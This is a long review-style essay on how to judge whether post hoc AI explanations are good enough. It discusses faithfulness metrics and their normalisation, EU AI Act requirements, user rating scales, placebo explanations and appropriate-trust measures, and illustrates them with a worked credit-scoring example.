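A benchmark can show that one explanation scores higher than another without showing that either is good enough to use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, describe the same problem in tests of a model's predictions. Machine-learning researchers mostly compare models with one another, but people who deploy them need to know whether a model works well enough for a particular job. An app that detects melanoma with 99.8% accuracy may still be useless, because the disease is so rare that an app that never reported it could be about as accurate.

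### The search for a threshold

Löfström and colleagues found no threshold for acceptable quality in the fifteen surveys they reviewed, even though they kept only criteria that researchers can measure in some form. They found none for appropriate trust either, the criterion they recommend for comparisons, so a study could find that one method produces more of it than another when both produce too little.

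Many developers never measure the quality of their explanations. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, examined 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem, used a post hoc method and called the result explainable. In 152 of these papers (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations in any way. The sample contains only open-access papers that mention SHAP or LIME, so the share may differ for other papers. Mainali and Weber also report that researchers have no commonly recognised scale for explanation quality.

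*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) calls for standardized metrics because none exist, and *XAI-Arena* (2026) finds that systematic comparisons of explanation quality are still limited. Researchers who need a cut-off choose their own. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) presents a system that withholds low-quality explanations, and its tests define low quality by a cut-off on stability and faithfulness scores. The system still beat its competitors when the researchers changed the cut-off, which makes the comparison more reliable but doesn't show that an explanation just above either cut-off would be good enough for a user.

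### Why one number cannot fit every model

Suppose a regulator required a comprehensiveness of at least 0.1 for the top feature, meaning that removing that feature must lower the model's output by at least 0.1. In the credit model, s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3, the clean record scores 0.2 for the applicant with every document, which is the highest possible score. Each proof of income scores 0, so an explanation that picked a feature at random would average 0.067.

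A second model computes 0.05·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.02·x3 for an applicant who again has all three features. This model is a plain sum, so its weights explain it completely and correctly. Its top feature has a comprehensiveness of 0.05, the highest any explanation of this model can reach. The regulator would still reject this explanation, but would accept an explanation of the credit model that names only the clean record.

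A longer rationale doesn't solve the problem. With two features, occlusion scores 0.2 on the credit model and passes easily, but a random pair of features would average 0.33.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with AOPC, which averages the fall in a model's output as features are removed in order of importance. They compared two models, each a weighted sum of four features. The weights were 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1 when every feature is present, and each model's weights are the correct attributions. Yet the correct explanation scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies on fewer features.

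How a model combines features affects the score even more. Edin and colleagues built one model from OR conditions, where either of two features is enough, and another from AND conditions, where both are necessary. AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model, so the best explanation of the OR model scores below the worst explanation of the AND model.

The highest attainable AOPC differs just as widely between trained language models. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw AOPC scores across models.

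### Three reference points for a raw score

Researchers have tried to make an explanation's score easier to interpret by comparing it with the score of a random explanation, the score of the same explanation with its feature ranking reversed, or the best and worst attainable scores. The table applies each comparison to the comprehensiveness of the top feature, written q.

| Reference point | Formula | Credit model, occlusion | Credit model, Shapley values | Second model, its own weights |
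|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | q | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Random explanation | (q − random) / (perfect − random) | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Inverted explanation | q − inverted | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.03 |
| Best and worst score | (q − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

**A random explanation.** *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, borrows the formula in the second row from weather forecasting, where it measures how much a forecast improves on a simple reference forecast. A value of 0 means the explanation is no better than a random one, and 1 means it is perfect. The table counts the best attainable score for each model as perfect, but the guide uses the end of the metric's scale, either 0 or 1. If a comprehensiveness of 1 counted as perfect, the best explanations of the two models would get only 0.14 and 0.02.

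Random numbers are also easy to beat. In the guide's robustness tests, every method scored between 0.85 and 0.93. But a method that gave every input the same explanation would score a perfectly stable 1, although its explanations would be worthless. User studies often compare explanations with no explanation at all, which is an even lower bar. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations satisfy users more than none, whether or not they are correct.

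In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) reverse an explanation's ranking of features, so that the most important feature becomes the least important, and subtract the reversed explanation's score from the original's. They call the difference the Quality Gap Estimate (QGE). It should be positive if the explanation is better than average and negative if it is worse. Calculating it takes only two runs of the metric, whereas a reliable average over random explanations takes many.

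To test QGE, Eiras-Franco and colleagues trained a network on data with ten features and scored all 3,628,800 possible rankings of those features for each of five inputs. QGE kept about 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original metric. Matching that by comparing with random explanations took more than six samples. For faithfulness correlation, an unstable metric, QGE offered little advantage over a single random sample.

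Edin and colleagues find the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking of the features could achieve, then rescale the actual score so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The next table uses the credit model to show how this differs from QGE. It averages the fall in the applicant's score as one, two and then all three features are removed.

| Order of removal | AOPC | QGE | Normalised AOPC |
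|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip, tax return, clean record (Shapley values) | 0.47 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Clean record, payslip, tax return (occlusion) | 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.5 |
| Payslip, clean record, tax return | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The last ranking has the lowest possible AOPC, but its QGE of 0 suggests average quality. Its reverse is equally bad, so comparing the two doesn't show how bad it is. Occlusion is average here, yet its QGE is lower than the worst ranking's. This is one of the reversals behind the missing 15%. Normalised AOPC keeps all three in the right order.

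This accuracy requires a lot of computation. The number of possible rankings grows so quickly with text length that Edin and colleagues could check all of them only for texts of up to twelve words. For longer texts, they used a search that keeps a few of the most promising rankings at each step. This search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Models trained on one collection of news articles needed a search that kept 200 times as many rankings at each step.

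Normalisation changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. On the news articles, the comprehensiveness rankings of models before and after normalisation had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.90 for methods. A bank choosing between occlusion and Shapley values for its existing model would gain little from normalising, but a bank comparing two models needs to do it.

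None of these reference points determines how much faithfulness a use requires. In Edin and colleagues' tests, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another. The second result is further from the best attainable, but the calculation doesn't show whether 0.44 is too low for a doctor or 0.75 is high enough. Normalisation doesn't determine which metric to use either. Occlusion gets a normalised score of 1 when only the top feature counts and 0.5 when the whole ranking does, while the Shapley values get 0 and 1 respectively.

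### Models with known answers

Researchers can also build a model whose correct explanation they know and measure how closely a method's explanation matches it. This gives "100% correct" a definite meaning. In many such tests, however, they plant a feature in artificial data, train a model on the data and take accurate predictions as proof that the model uses that feature, although it may have learned to use something else. Success on an artificial model is also weak evidence of how a method will perform on a bank's own model.

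In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how correct an explanation has to be before it helps people. They generated line graphs and a simulated AI that sorted them into two classes by peaks or troughs in one region, so the correct explanation was known. Heatmaps meant to highlight that region overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for another 20 without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

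| Overlap with the true region | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, and a further cut to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues conclude that there may be a threshold between 70% and 100%. They could not locate it more precisely because the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

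This is much closer to a usable threshold than a comparison with random numbers, since it connects the quality of an explanation to what people can do with it. But a bank could not adopt 85% as its pass mark, because the percentage measures overlap on a graph and nobody knows what comprehensiveness or infidelity scores it corresponds to. Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly. Somebody would still have to decide how many users need to understand the model, and how well.

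### What European law requires

Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sets out what the Act requires providers and users of such systems to explain. Under Articles 13 and 14, the company that provides a high-risk system must give its customers instructions that cover the system's abilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs and how people can oversee it. Under Article 86, a bank that uses such a system to help decide on loans must give applicants "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so that they can contest it.

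Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 sets a numerical level of faithfulness, stability or understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found the Act's rules too abstract to easily yield specific explainability metrics.

The Act doesn't set a number for accuracy either, although accuracy is much easier to measure. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" for high-risk systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that EU product law usually states the result a manufacturer must achieve and leaves technical details to standards. They also argue that choosing a threshold is partly a moral decision. A melanoma detector can miss cancers or alarm healthy people, and no formula determines how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. Setting a threshold for explanations involves similar choices, such as whether leaving out a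 reason is worse than including a false one.

A high faithfulness score may not satisfy Article 86. If, as before, the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, it turns down an applicant with a clean record but no proof of income, who scores 0.2. Occlusion and Shapley values both give (0, 0, 0.2), which correctly predicts the result of removing any combination of features, so infidelity is 0, the best possible score. But the explanation includes only her clean record, which counted in her favour, and doesn't show that proof of income would have got her the loan. A comparison with an approved applicant, as in the American credit-denial notices, would reveal the missing proof of income. A higher pass mark would not correct this problem, because it comes from the question the explanation answers.

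*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, giving companies longer to prepare.

### What technical standards add

A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that such standards turn policy into requirements and test methods that an auditor can check, and that they are hard to write while mature, shared methods are still emerging. Explanation metrics are a clear example of this difficulty, because changing a setting can reverse the rankings they produce.

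Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard on accuracy and robustness to focus on procedure, such as how to choose metrics and what to document. European standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across fields. A standard for explanations would face the same obstacles, and there is less agreement about what it should measure.

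The most relevant international document is TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that the standards organizations ISO and IEC published in September 2025. It describes explanation methods, relates them to the aims of developers, users, auditors and regulators, and offers a taxonomy to help them comply with regulations. A draft from March 2025 defines two qualities that could support a threshold. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes suggested by an explanation match the system's actual decisions, and simulatability is people's ability to work out the output for themselves. ISO/IEC attach no number to either definition. The specification's published scope covers describing methods and giving guidance, but not certifying that an explanation is good enough.

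Sovrano and colleagues tried to connect the law to particular methods. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, starting with ratings from ChatGPT and changing all of them after reviewing the literature. SHAP, for example, received 5 for leaving out irrelevant features, and LIME received 2. The researchers then combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each article of the Act, based on the properties the article seems to require.

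A bank can use these scores to draw up a shortlist, but not as a legal test. Sovrano and colleagues rated the methods relative to one another, so the scores are meaningful only within that group, and the researchers warn against treating them as proof of compliance. SHAP's score of 5 also applies only to exact Shapley values, which a bank whose model has many features would probably have to approximate. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that engineers could choose methods to meet the legal minimum once somebody has set a threshold for each property, but their scores don't provide those thresholds.

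### Should regulators set a pass mark?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators need reliable metrics because companies can currently present almost any explanation as adequate. Auditors have no standard to check these explanations against, so explainability could become a formality. A shared metric would let a company demonstrate compliance and make it harder to choose whichever test makes its method look best.

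Seth and Sankarapu also describe the objection that a universal metric is unrealistic. Hospitals need explanations that help doctors make clinical decisions, while financial auditors care more about fairness and tracing how a decision was made. An expert may also notice a problem that no formula covers. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a compromise in which all fields share basic tests for qualities such as fidelity and robustness, and each field adds its own tests and expert judgement. This would make results easier to compare, but each field would still have to choose its pass marks.

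A fixed pass mark also gives companies a reason to improve the score instead of the explanation. To pass the 0.1 test, the owner of the second model could multiply its scores and its approval cut-off by ten. Every applicant would get the same decision and the explanation would rank the features in the same order, but comprehensiveness would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Normalisation prevents this, but it would not stop the owner of the credit model from switching to an explanation that names only the clean record, which has the best attainable score for one feature. A developer could also train a model that relies on fewer features, which raises raw AOPC in Edin and colleagues' examples even when both models' explanations are perfect.

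Seth and Sankarapu want metrics whose settings nobody can manipulate. That is difficult when a setting, such as the number of features to remove, helps determine what the metric measures. It would be more practical to have a regulator or an independent auditor fix the settings before the company runs the test.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes another approach for the AI Act's robustness requirement. The company that uses a system declares its own threshold and justifies it:

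threshold = max( floor, claimed level − tolerated loss )

The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose a provider claims that its system passes 90% of robustness tests, and the user tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points. If the floor is 80%, the system has to pass at least 85% of the tests. The paper describes the subjectivity as "surfaced and made auditable, not eliminated".

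A bank could use the same formula for explanations. It would have to publish the metric, the settings and the reasons for its threshold, and a regulator could challenge any of them. But the formula needs a credible minimum, and no benchmark or standard yet provides one for explanations. Without that minimum, a provider that claimed little and a bank that tolerated a large loss could set the threshold as low as they liked.

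## What satisfaction and trust ratings measure

Computed metrics don't involve the people who use an explanation, so many researchers ask those people what they think. In a typical rating study, participants see a model's output with an explanation and mark how strongly they agree with statements about the explanation or the model, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The researchers then average the answers for each explanation method and compare the averages.

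A bank could run such a study with the credit model from the earlier sections by showing its loan officers the applicant who has every document and scores 0.8. Half of the officers would get the occlusion explanation, (0, 0, 0.2), and half would get the Shapley values, (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). If the Shapley values got higher ratings, the bank would know that its officers liked that explanation better.

### Two questionnaires

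Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including one about whether the explanation gives enough detail about how the software works. Researchers add up or average the ratings.

Hoffman and his co-authors chose the statements by asking 35 people at a meeting of DARPA, the US defence research agency, whether each one was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing. Average agreement within professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and 0.50 is a common minimum.

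They also tested whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation, some of which the researchers had deliberately made sparse and partly wrong. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence that the scale is valid. Eight statements rated from 1 to 5 can total at most 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale or a different scoring rule, and none of the explanations described a trained machine-learning model.

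The scale did better on internal consistency, which researchers often measure with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

where k is the number of items. Alpha is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. It was 0.86 in the original work and 0.746 in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which used an eight-item version. A high alpha doesn't show what the statements measure, though. Eight ways of saying "I like this" would also have one.

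Holzinger, Carrington and Müller introduced the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019) as a quick test of an explanation or the interface that presents it. One of its ten statements is about whether users could understand the explanations without help, and another is about whether the explanations arrived promptly. *APOLLO* (2024) used the scale to evaluate warnings about phishing emails.

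Users answer on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and Holzinger and his co-authors warn that the steps between answers may not be equal. This can change which method ranks higher. Suppose two people both agree with a statement about method A, which scores 4 and 4. For method B, one strongly agrees and the other disagrees, so it scores 5 and 2. Method A has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. If strong agreement counted as 7, because people reserve it for things that convince them, B would have the higher average, 4.5 to 4.

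Holzinger and his co-authors were still evaluating the scale in medicine when they published it. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes a later Italian version. After experts judged the items, the researchers removed the one about whether most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, and reworded three others. Total scores from the nine-item Italian version and the ten-item English version are therefore not directly comparable.

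Neither questionnaire has an item on whether the explanation correctly describes the model. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale mentions accuracy, but only the accuracy of the software.

### A false explanation can look sensible

Adding an item about correctness wouldn't help, because participants usually can't see how the model works. Suppose a second bank uses the first section's model 0.6 + 0.2·x3, which ignores proof of income. Loan officers at both banks see a score of 0.8 for the applicant with every document and two possible explanations, (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), but not the formulas.

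At the second bank, the explanation (0, 0, 0.2) is true and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) is false, but officers who expect income to matter would probably prefer the false one. Because the officers at the two banks have the same information, their ratings can differ only through chance or differences between the officers. The ratings measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what people already believe, and not faithfulness, which depends on the formula.

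Officers who had watched the second model score hundreds of applicants might notice that income made no difference. In that case, counting how many scores they could predict correctly would be a more direct test.

In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that plausible explanations can mislead people. They asked 41 domain experts whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. Experts found the model untrustworthy when they saw how it worked, but two misleading explanations persuaded people to trust it. Their answers seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) cites Jin, who criticizes the common use of plausibility as a criterion and argues that researchers need evaluation goals specific to explainability.

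### Ratings compared with performance

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether ratings could be an easy way to predict which explanations help people. They used photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each plate was above a certain percentage, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgments with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

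In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and both kinds of explanation. Participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, when predicting the AI's decision | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust, when making their own decision | 3.44 | 3.68 |
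| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed photographs, and 63% preferred the lists. But they caught fewer of its mistakes with the lists. Buçinca and her co-authors repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

In this study, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Trust ratings were therefore a good guide to whether to explain at all, but they favored the explanation that was worse for catching errors. The researchers designed the explanations themselves, so the study didn't test any particular post hoc method.

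Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that usually leads to the same output. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the output. Prototype, a model in its own right, compares the case with a similar one. Composite combines the other four. The models classified people's incomes from personal records and the sentiment of film reviews. The participants, 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

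| Method | Rating, incomes | Change in accuracy, incomes | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |

The changes are in percentage points. Ranking the methods by ratings and by accuracy gives the same order for six of the ten pairs of methods on incomes and seven on reviews, compared with five expected by chance for each. But only LIME's improvement on incomes was statistically significant, so the order of the other methods is very uncertain.

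Hase and Bansal also checked whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly. For the income data, they estimated that accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points when the rating was 5 rather than 4. This range includes zero, but a gain of 5 points for each step in the rating would be useful. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

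In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that traced a language model's claims to evidence in research papers. They reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate change. The interface isn't a post hoc explanation method, but the gap between what people reported and what they did resembles the older results.

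### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information. The idea comes from a 1978 psychology study by Langer and colleagues, which found that people would accept a small inconvenience when given an empty reason for it. If participants rate a placebo as highly as a real explanation, their ratings must reflect something other than the content of the explanations.

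In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best ages for claiming US Social Security benefits. During practice, a third of them got no explanations. Another third got placebo explanations, such as a statement that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The rest got explanations they could use, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

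People who had seen the useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for those without explanations. Only their difference from the placebo group was statistically significant, but the useful explanations led to significantly higher bonus payments than in either of the other groups.

Shymanski and his co-authors conclude that participants found the placebos and the useful explanations equally satisfying. Their data support this for only one of three ratings, satisfaction with the AI agent, where the two groups' averages were equivalent to within half a point on a 7-point scale. Two of the three statements used for that rating were about enjoying the agent or working with it. For satisfaction with the practice session and how helpful participants found the explanations, the results did not establish either a difference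 between the groups or equivalence.

Those two ratings were also higher among people who made smaller errors, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.32 between rating and error. Participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have rated the explanations highly because they had just done well.

The placebo group was not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations, though the researchers had expected it to be. Other placebo studies have had mixed results. Shymanski and his co-authors describe a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which real and placebo explanations raised trust in a system for healthy choices by the same amount. But in a 2019 study by Nourani and colleagues, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps produced significantly different levels of confidence. People can sometimes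 spot an empty explanation, perhaps more easily when it's a heatmap of a picture they can check.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, replaced the human participants with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a written account of the SHAP values. In one task, they estimated the size of the forecast's error and were right 41.7% of the time with only the SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the written account. The difference was not significant. Across the experiments, the written accounts raised the models' stated confidence but not their accuracy, and a placebo control indicated that the mere presence of text caused the increase. These results don't show how people would react, but they suggest that having language models fill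 in the questionnaires doesn't avoid the problems of rating studies.

### When scales overlap and when they conflict

Researchers often report satisfaction, trust and understanding separately. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) tested whether six such scales were statistically distinct in a study of explanations for spotting fake reviews. One test it used, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, compares correlations between items on different scales with correlations between items on the same scale. Scales with a ratio above about 0.85 or 0.90 are too similar to separate, and many of the ratios exceeded this limit. The researchers still analysed the scales separately because earlier work treats them as different concepts. But if participants answer all the questions in much the same way, high scores for satisfaction, trust and understanding may amount to one favourable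 result.

Trust and predictability ratings can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) compared bar charts with saliency explanations, which highlight parts of the input. People trusted the system significantly less with saliency explanations but rated it as significantly more predictable. This happened even though people who rated the system as predictable also tended to trust it.

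This is possible because a correlation describes differences between people. Somebody who likes computers may give high ratings on every scale, whatever the explanation. Changing the explanation can still raise ratings on one scale and lower them on another. A bank choosing between the two formats would have to decide whether it cared more about trust or predictability, much as it has to choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

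### Why ratings from different studies cannot be pooled

Combining small rating studies to get a more reliable result would require similar questions, tasks and comparisons. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) reviewed 73 papers that compared at least two conditions, such as two types of explanation or an explanation and none. Only 19 used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. The rest used their own questions or adapted them from a source that no other paper used.

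The 73 papers describe 77 studies, which together measured 30 qualities. Trust in the system was measured most often (46 studies), followed by understanding of the system (31), satisfaction with the explanation (22) and performance on the task (20). The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", so the first two figures are probably too high for the field as a whole. The review also left out explanations of images.

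Several studies took their trust questions from the same framework, which McKnight and colleagues developed for online shops, but they didn't all ask the same questions. One team used one of the three items on the system's benevolence and one of the four on its competence. Another used two benevolence items and three competence items, and replaced some of the wording. Some papers didn't specify which items they used.

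The version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale meant for users has eight items and five possible answers. Of the four studies in the review that used the scale, two had those numbers, one had five items and seven possible answers, and one gave no details. According to the review, none of the four kept the scale's original form, which it describes as nine items with three possible answers, but that was the form on which experts at the DARPA meeting judged the draft items. The review adds that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) shortened the scale to seven items in *Measures for explainable AI*, so future studies may differ again.

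Even identical questions wouldn't be enough to rank explanations across studies that use different tasks. In both of Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, people rated the same statement about trust on the same scale. If one team had tested only the similar plates, with people making their own decisions, and another had tested only the ingredient lists, with people predicting the AI's decision, the plates would have scored slightly higher, at 3.44 to 3.40. If the teams had swapped tasks, the lists would have scored higher, at 3.68 to 3.55.

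The study procedure may also affect which explanations people prefer. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, although most people in the online experiment had preferred the lists. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. This is only a possible reason, because the group was small and differed from the online participants in other ways.

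The choice of measure can also decide whether explanations seem to work. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally improved people's ratings of their own understanding of a model, but had mixed effects on tests of that understanding. About half of the studies that measured trust found a benefit. Of the papers listed in the survey, 22 measured understanding by self-report and 25 by a test, but nine did both. Without both measures from the same people, it's hard to tell whether participants overestimate their understanding or the studies used different tasks. Chromik and colleagues, who took both measures, found that people rated their understanding lower after a test than before it.

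### What ratings are good for

The argument for ratings is that explanations are for people. The full formula of a neural network is perfectly faithful, but a loan officer can't use millions of parameters. *Metrics for Explainable AI* treats explanation as an interaction, because what counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. A bank can't learn from computed metrics that its staff find a chart confusing or don't have time to read it.

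Users may also know things about their work that a developer doesn't. The 2024 review describes interviews with staff at financial companies who already used feature attributions. Fraud investigators said a list of important features wasn't enough, because they needed to see how the features fitted together into a plausible story. Staff who approved credit didn't mention this need. Measuring only faithfulness would not have revealed this difference.

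Ratings can show whether people find an explanation clear, like it and say they would use the tool. A bank would benefit from knowing this before spending money on the tool, since staff may ignore an explanation they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues criticize relying on ratings but think that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI. They want researchers to use ratings alongside measures of performance. Shymanski and colleagues add that ratings may be more informative when they come from experts in the task.

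*Position* (2020) argues that satisfaction ratings are reasonable for assessing one or a few explanations, but that researchers need other methods to evaluate explanations at scale. Löfström and colleagues likewise reserve satisfaction ratings for studying a single method. For instance, a bank that had already chosen Shapley values could ask the same loan officers the same questions about two layouts. Both layouts would show the same values for the same model, so neither could get higher ratings by being less faithful. If the bank wanted to compare Shapley values with occlusion, Löfström and colleagues would have it measure appropriate trust instead.

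## Measuring what users do instead of what they say

To measure appropriate trust, a researcher shows people a model's outputs with explanations, lets them follow or reject each output, and checks their choices against the right answers:

appropriate trust = (correct outputs followed + wrong outputs rejected) / all outputs

A user who follows every output gets a score equal to the model's accuracy. Löfström and colleagues define misuse as trusting a model more than its accuracy justifies, and disuse as trusting it too little. An explanation method can therefore create high trust but low appropriate trust.

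Löfström and colleagues argue that satisfaction and curiosity shape a user's mental model of how the system works, which in turn shapes her decisions. If so, researchers could compare users' decisions without first agreeing on how to measure curiosity.

A bank could run this test on old loan files, because it knows which borrowers repaid. It doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it would have to leave them out.

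### The same score with different mistakes

Suppose a model recommends 100 applicants for loans, and 80 of them would repay. One group of loan officers sees explanations from method A, and another sees those from method B.

| | Method A | Method B | Follow every output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed, of 80 | 78 | 66 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Appropriate trust, of 100 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
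| Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Cost if accepting a wrong output costs 5 | 82 | 34 | 100 |

Appropriate trust is the same for both methods, although the officers behave very differently. With method A they lend to 16 people who will default, which is over-reliance on the model. With method B they turn away 14 good customers, which is under-reliance. If a lost customer costs the bank 1 unit and a default costs 5, the mistakes cost 82 units with method A and 34 with method B. Refusing all 100 applicants would cost 80, slightly less than method A. If losing a customer were the more expensive mistake, method A would be better.

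The score also depends on the model's accuracy. Officers using method A follow 97.5% of correct outputs and reject 20% of wrong ones, while those using method B follow 82.5% of correct outputs and reject 80% of wrong ones. The next table applies these rates to a more accurate model and a less accurate one.

| Correct outputs, of 100 | Method A | Method B | Follow every output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 93.6 | 82.4 | 95 |
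| 80 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| 60 | 66.5 | 81.5 | 60 |

Method A ranks first with the better model and method B with the worse one, although the officers' ability to recognise mistakes stays the same. In practice, people might also change their behaviour as they learn how good a model is.

The result of the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues could reverse in the same way. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, and people made slightly more correct decisions overall when they saw photographs of similar plates than when they saw lists of ingredients. If people kept following and rejecting advice at the same rates, the lists would lead to more correct decisions with any AI that was right more than about 83% of the time.

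### Reporting the mistakes separately

Reporting over-reliance and under-reliance separately can avoid much of this problem, but researchers don't agree on how to define either one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, a concept much like appropriate trust. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

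Ten of the studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts wrong outputs followed and correct ones rejected. Another ten used a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Participants make a decision on their own, see the AI's advice and then decide again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the two resulting measures:

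relative AI reliance = own mistakes corrected after correct advice / all own mistakes that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept despite wrong advice / all correct decisions that met wrong advice

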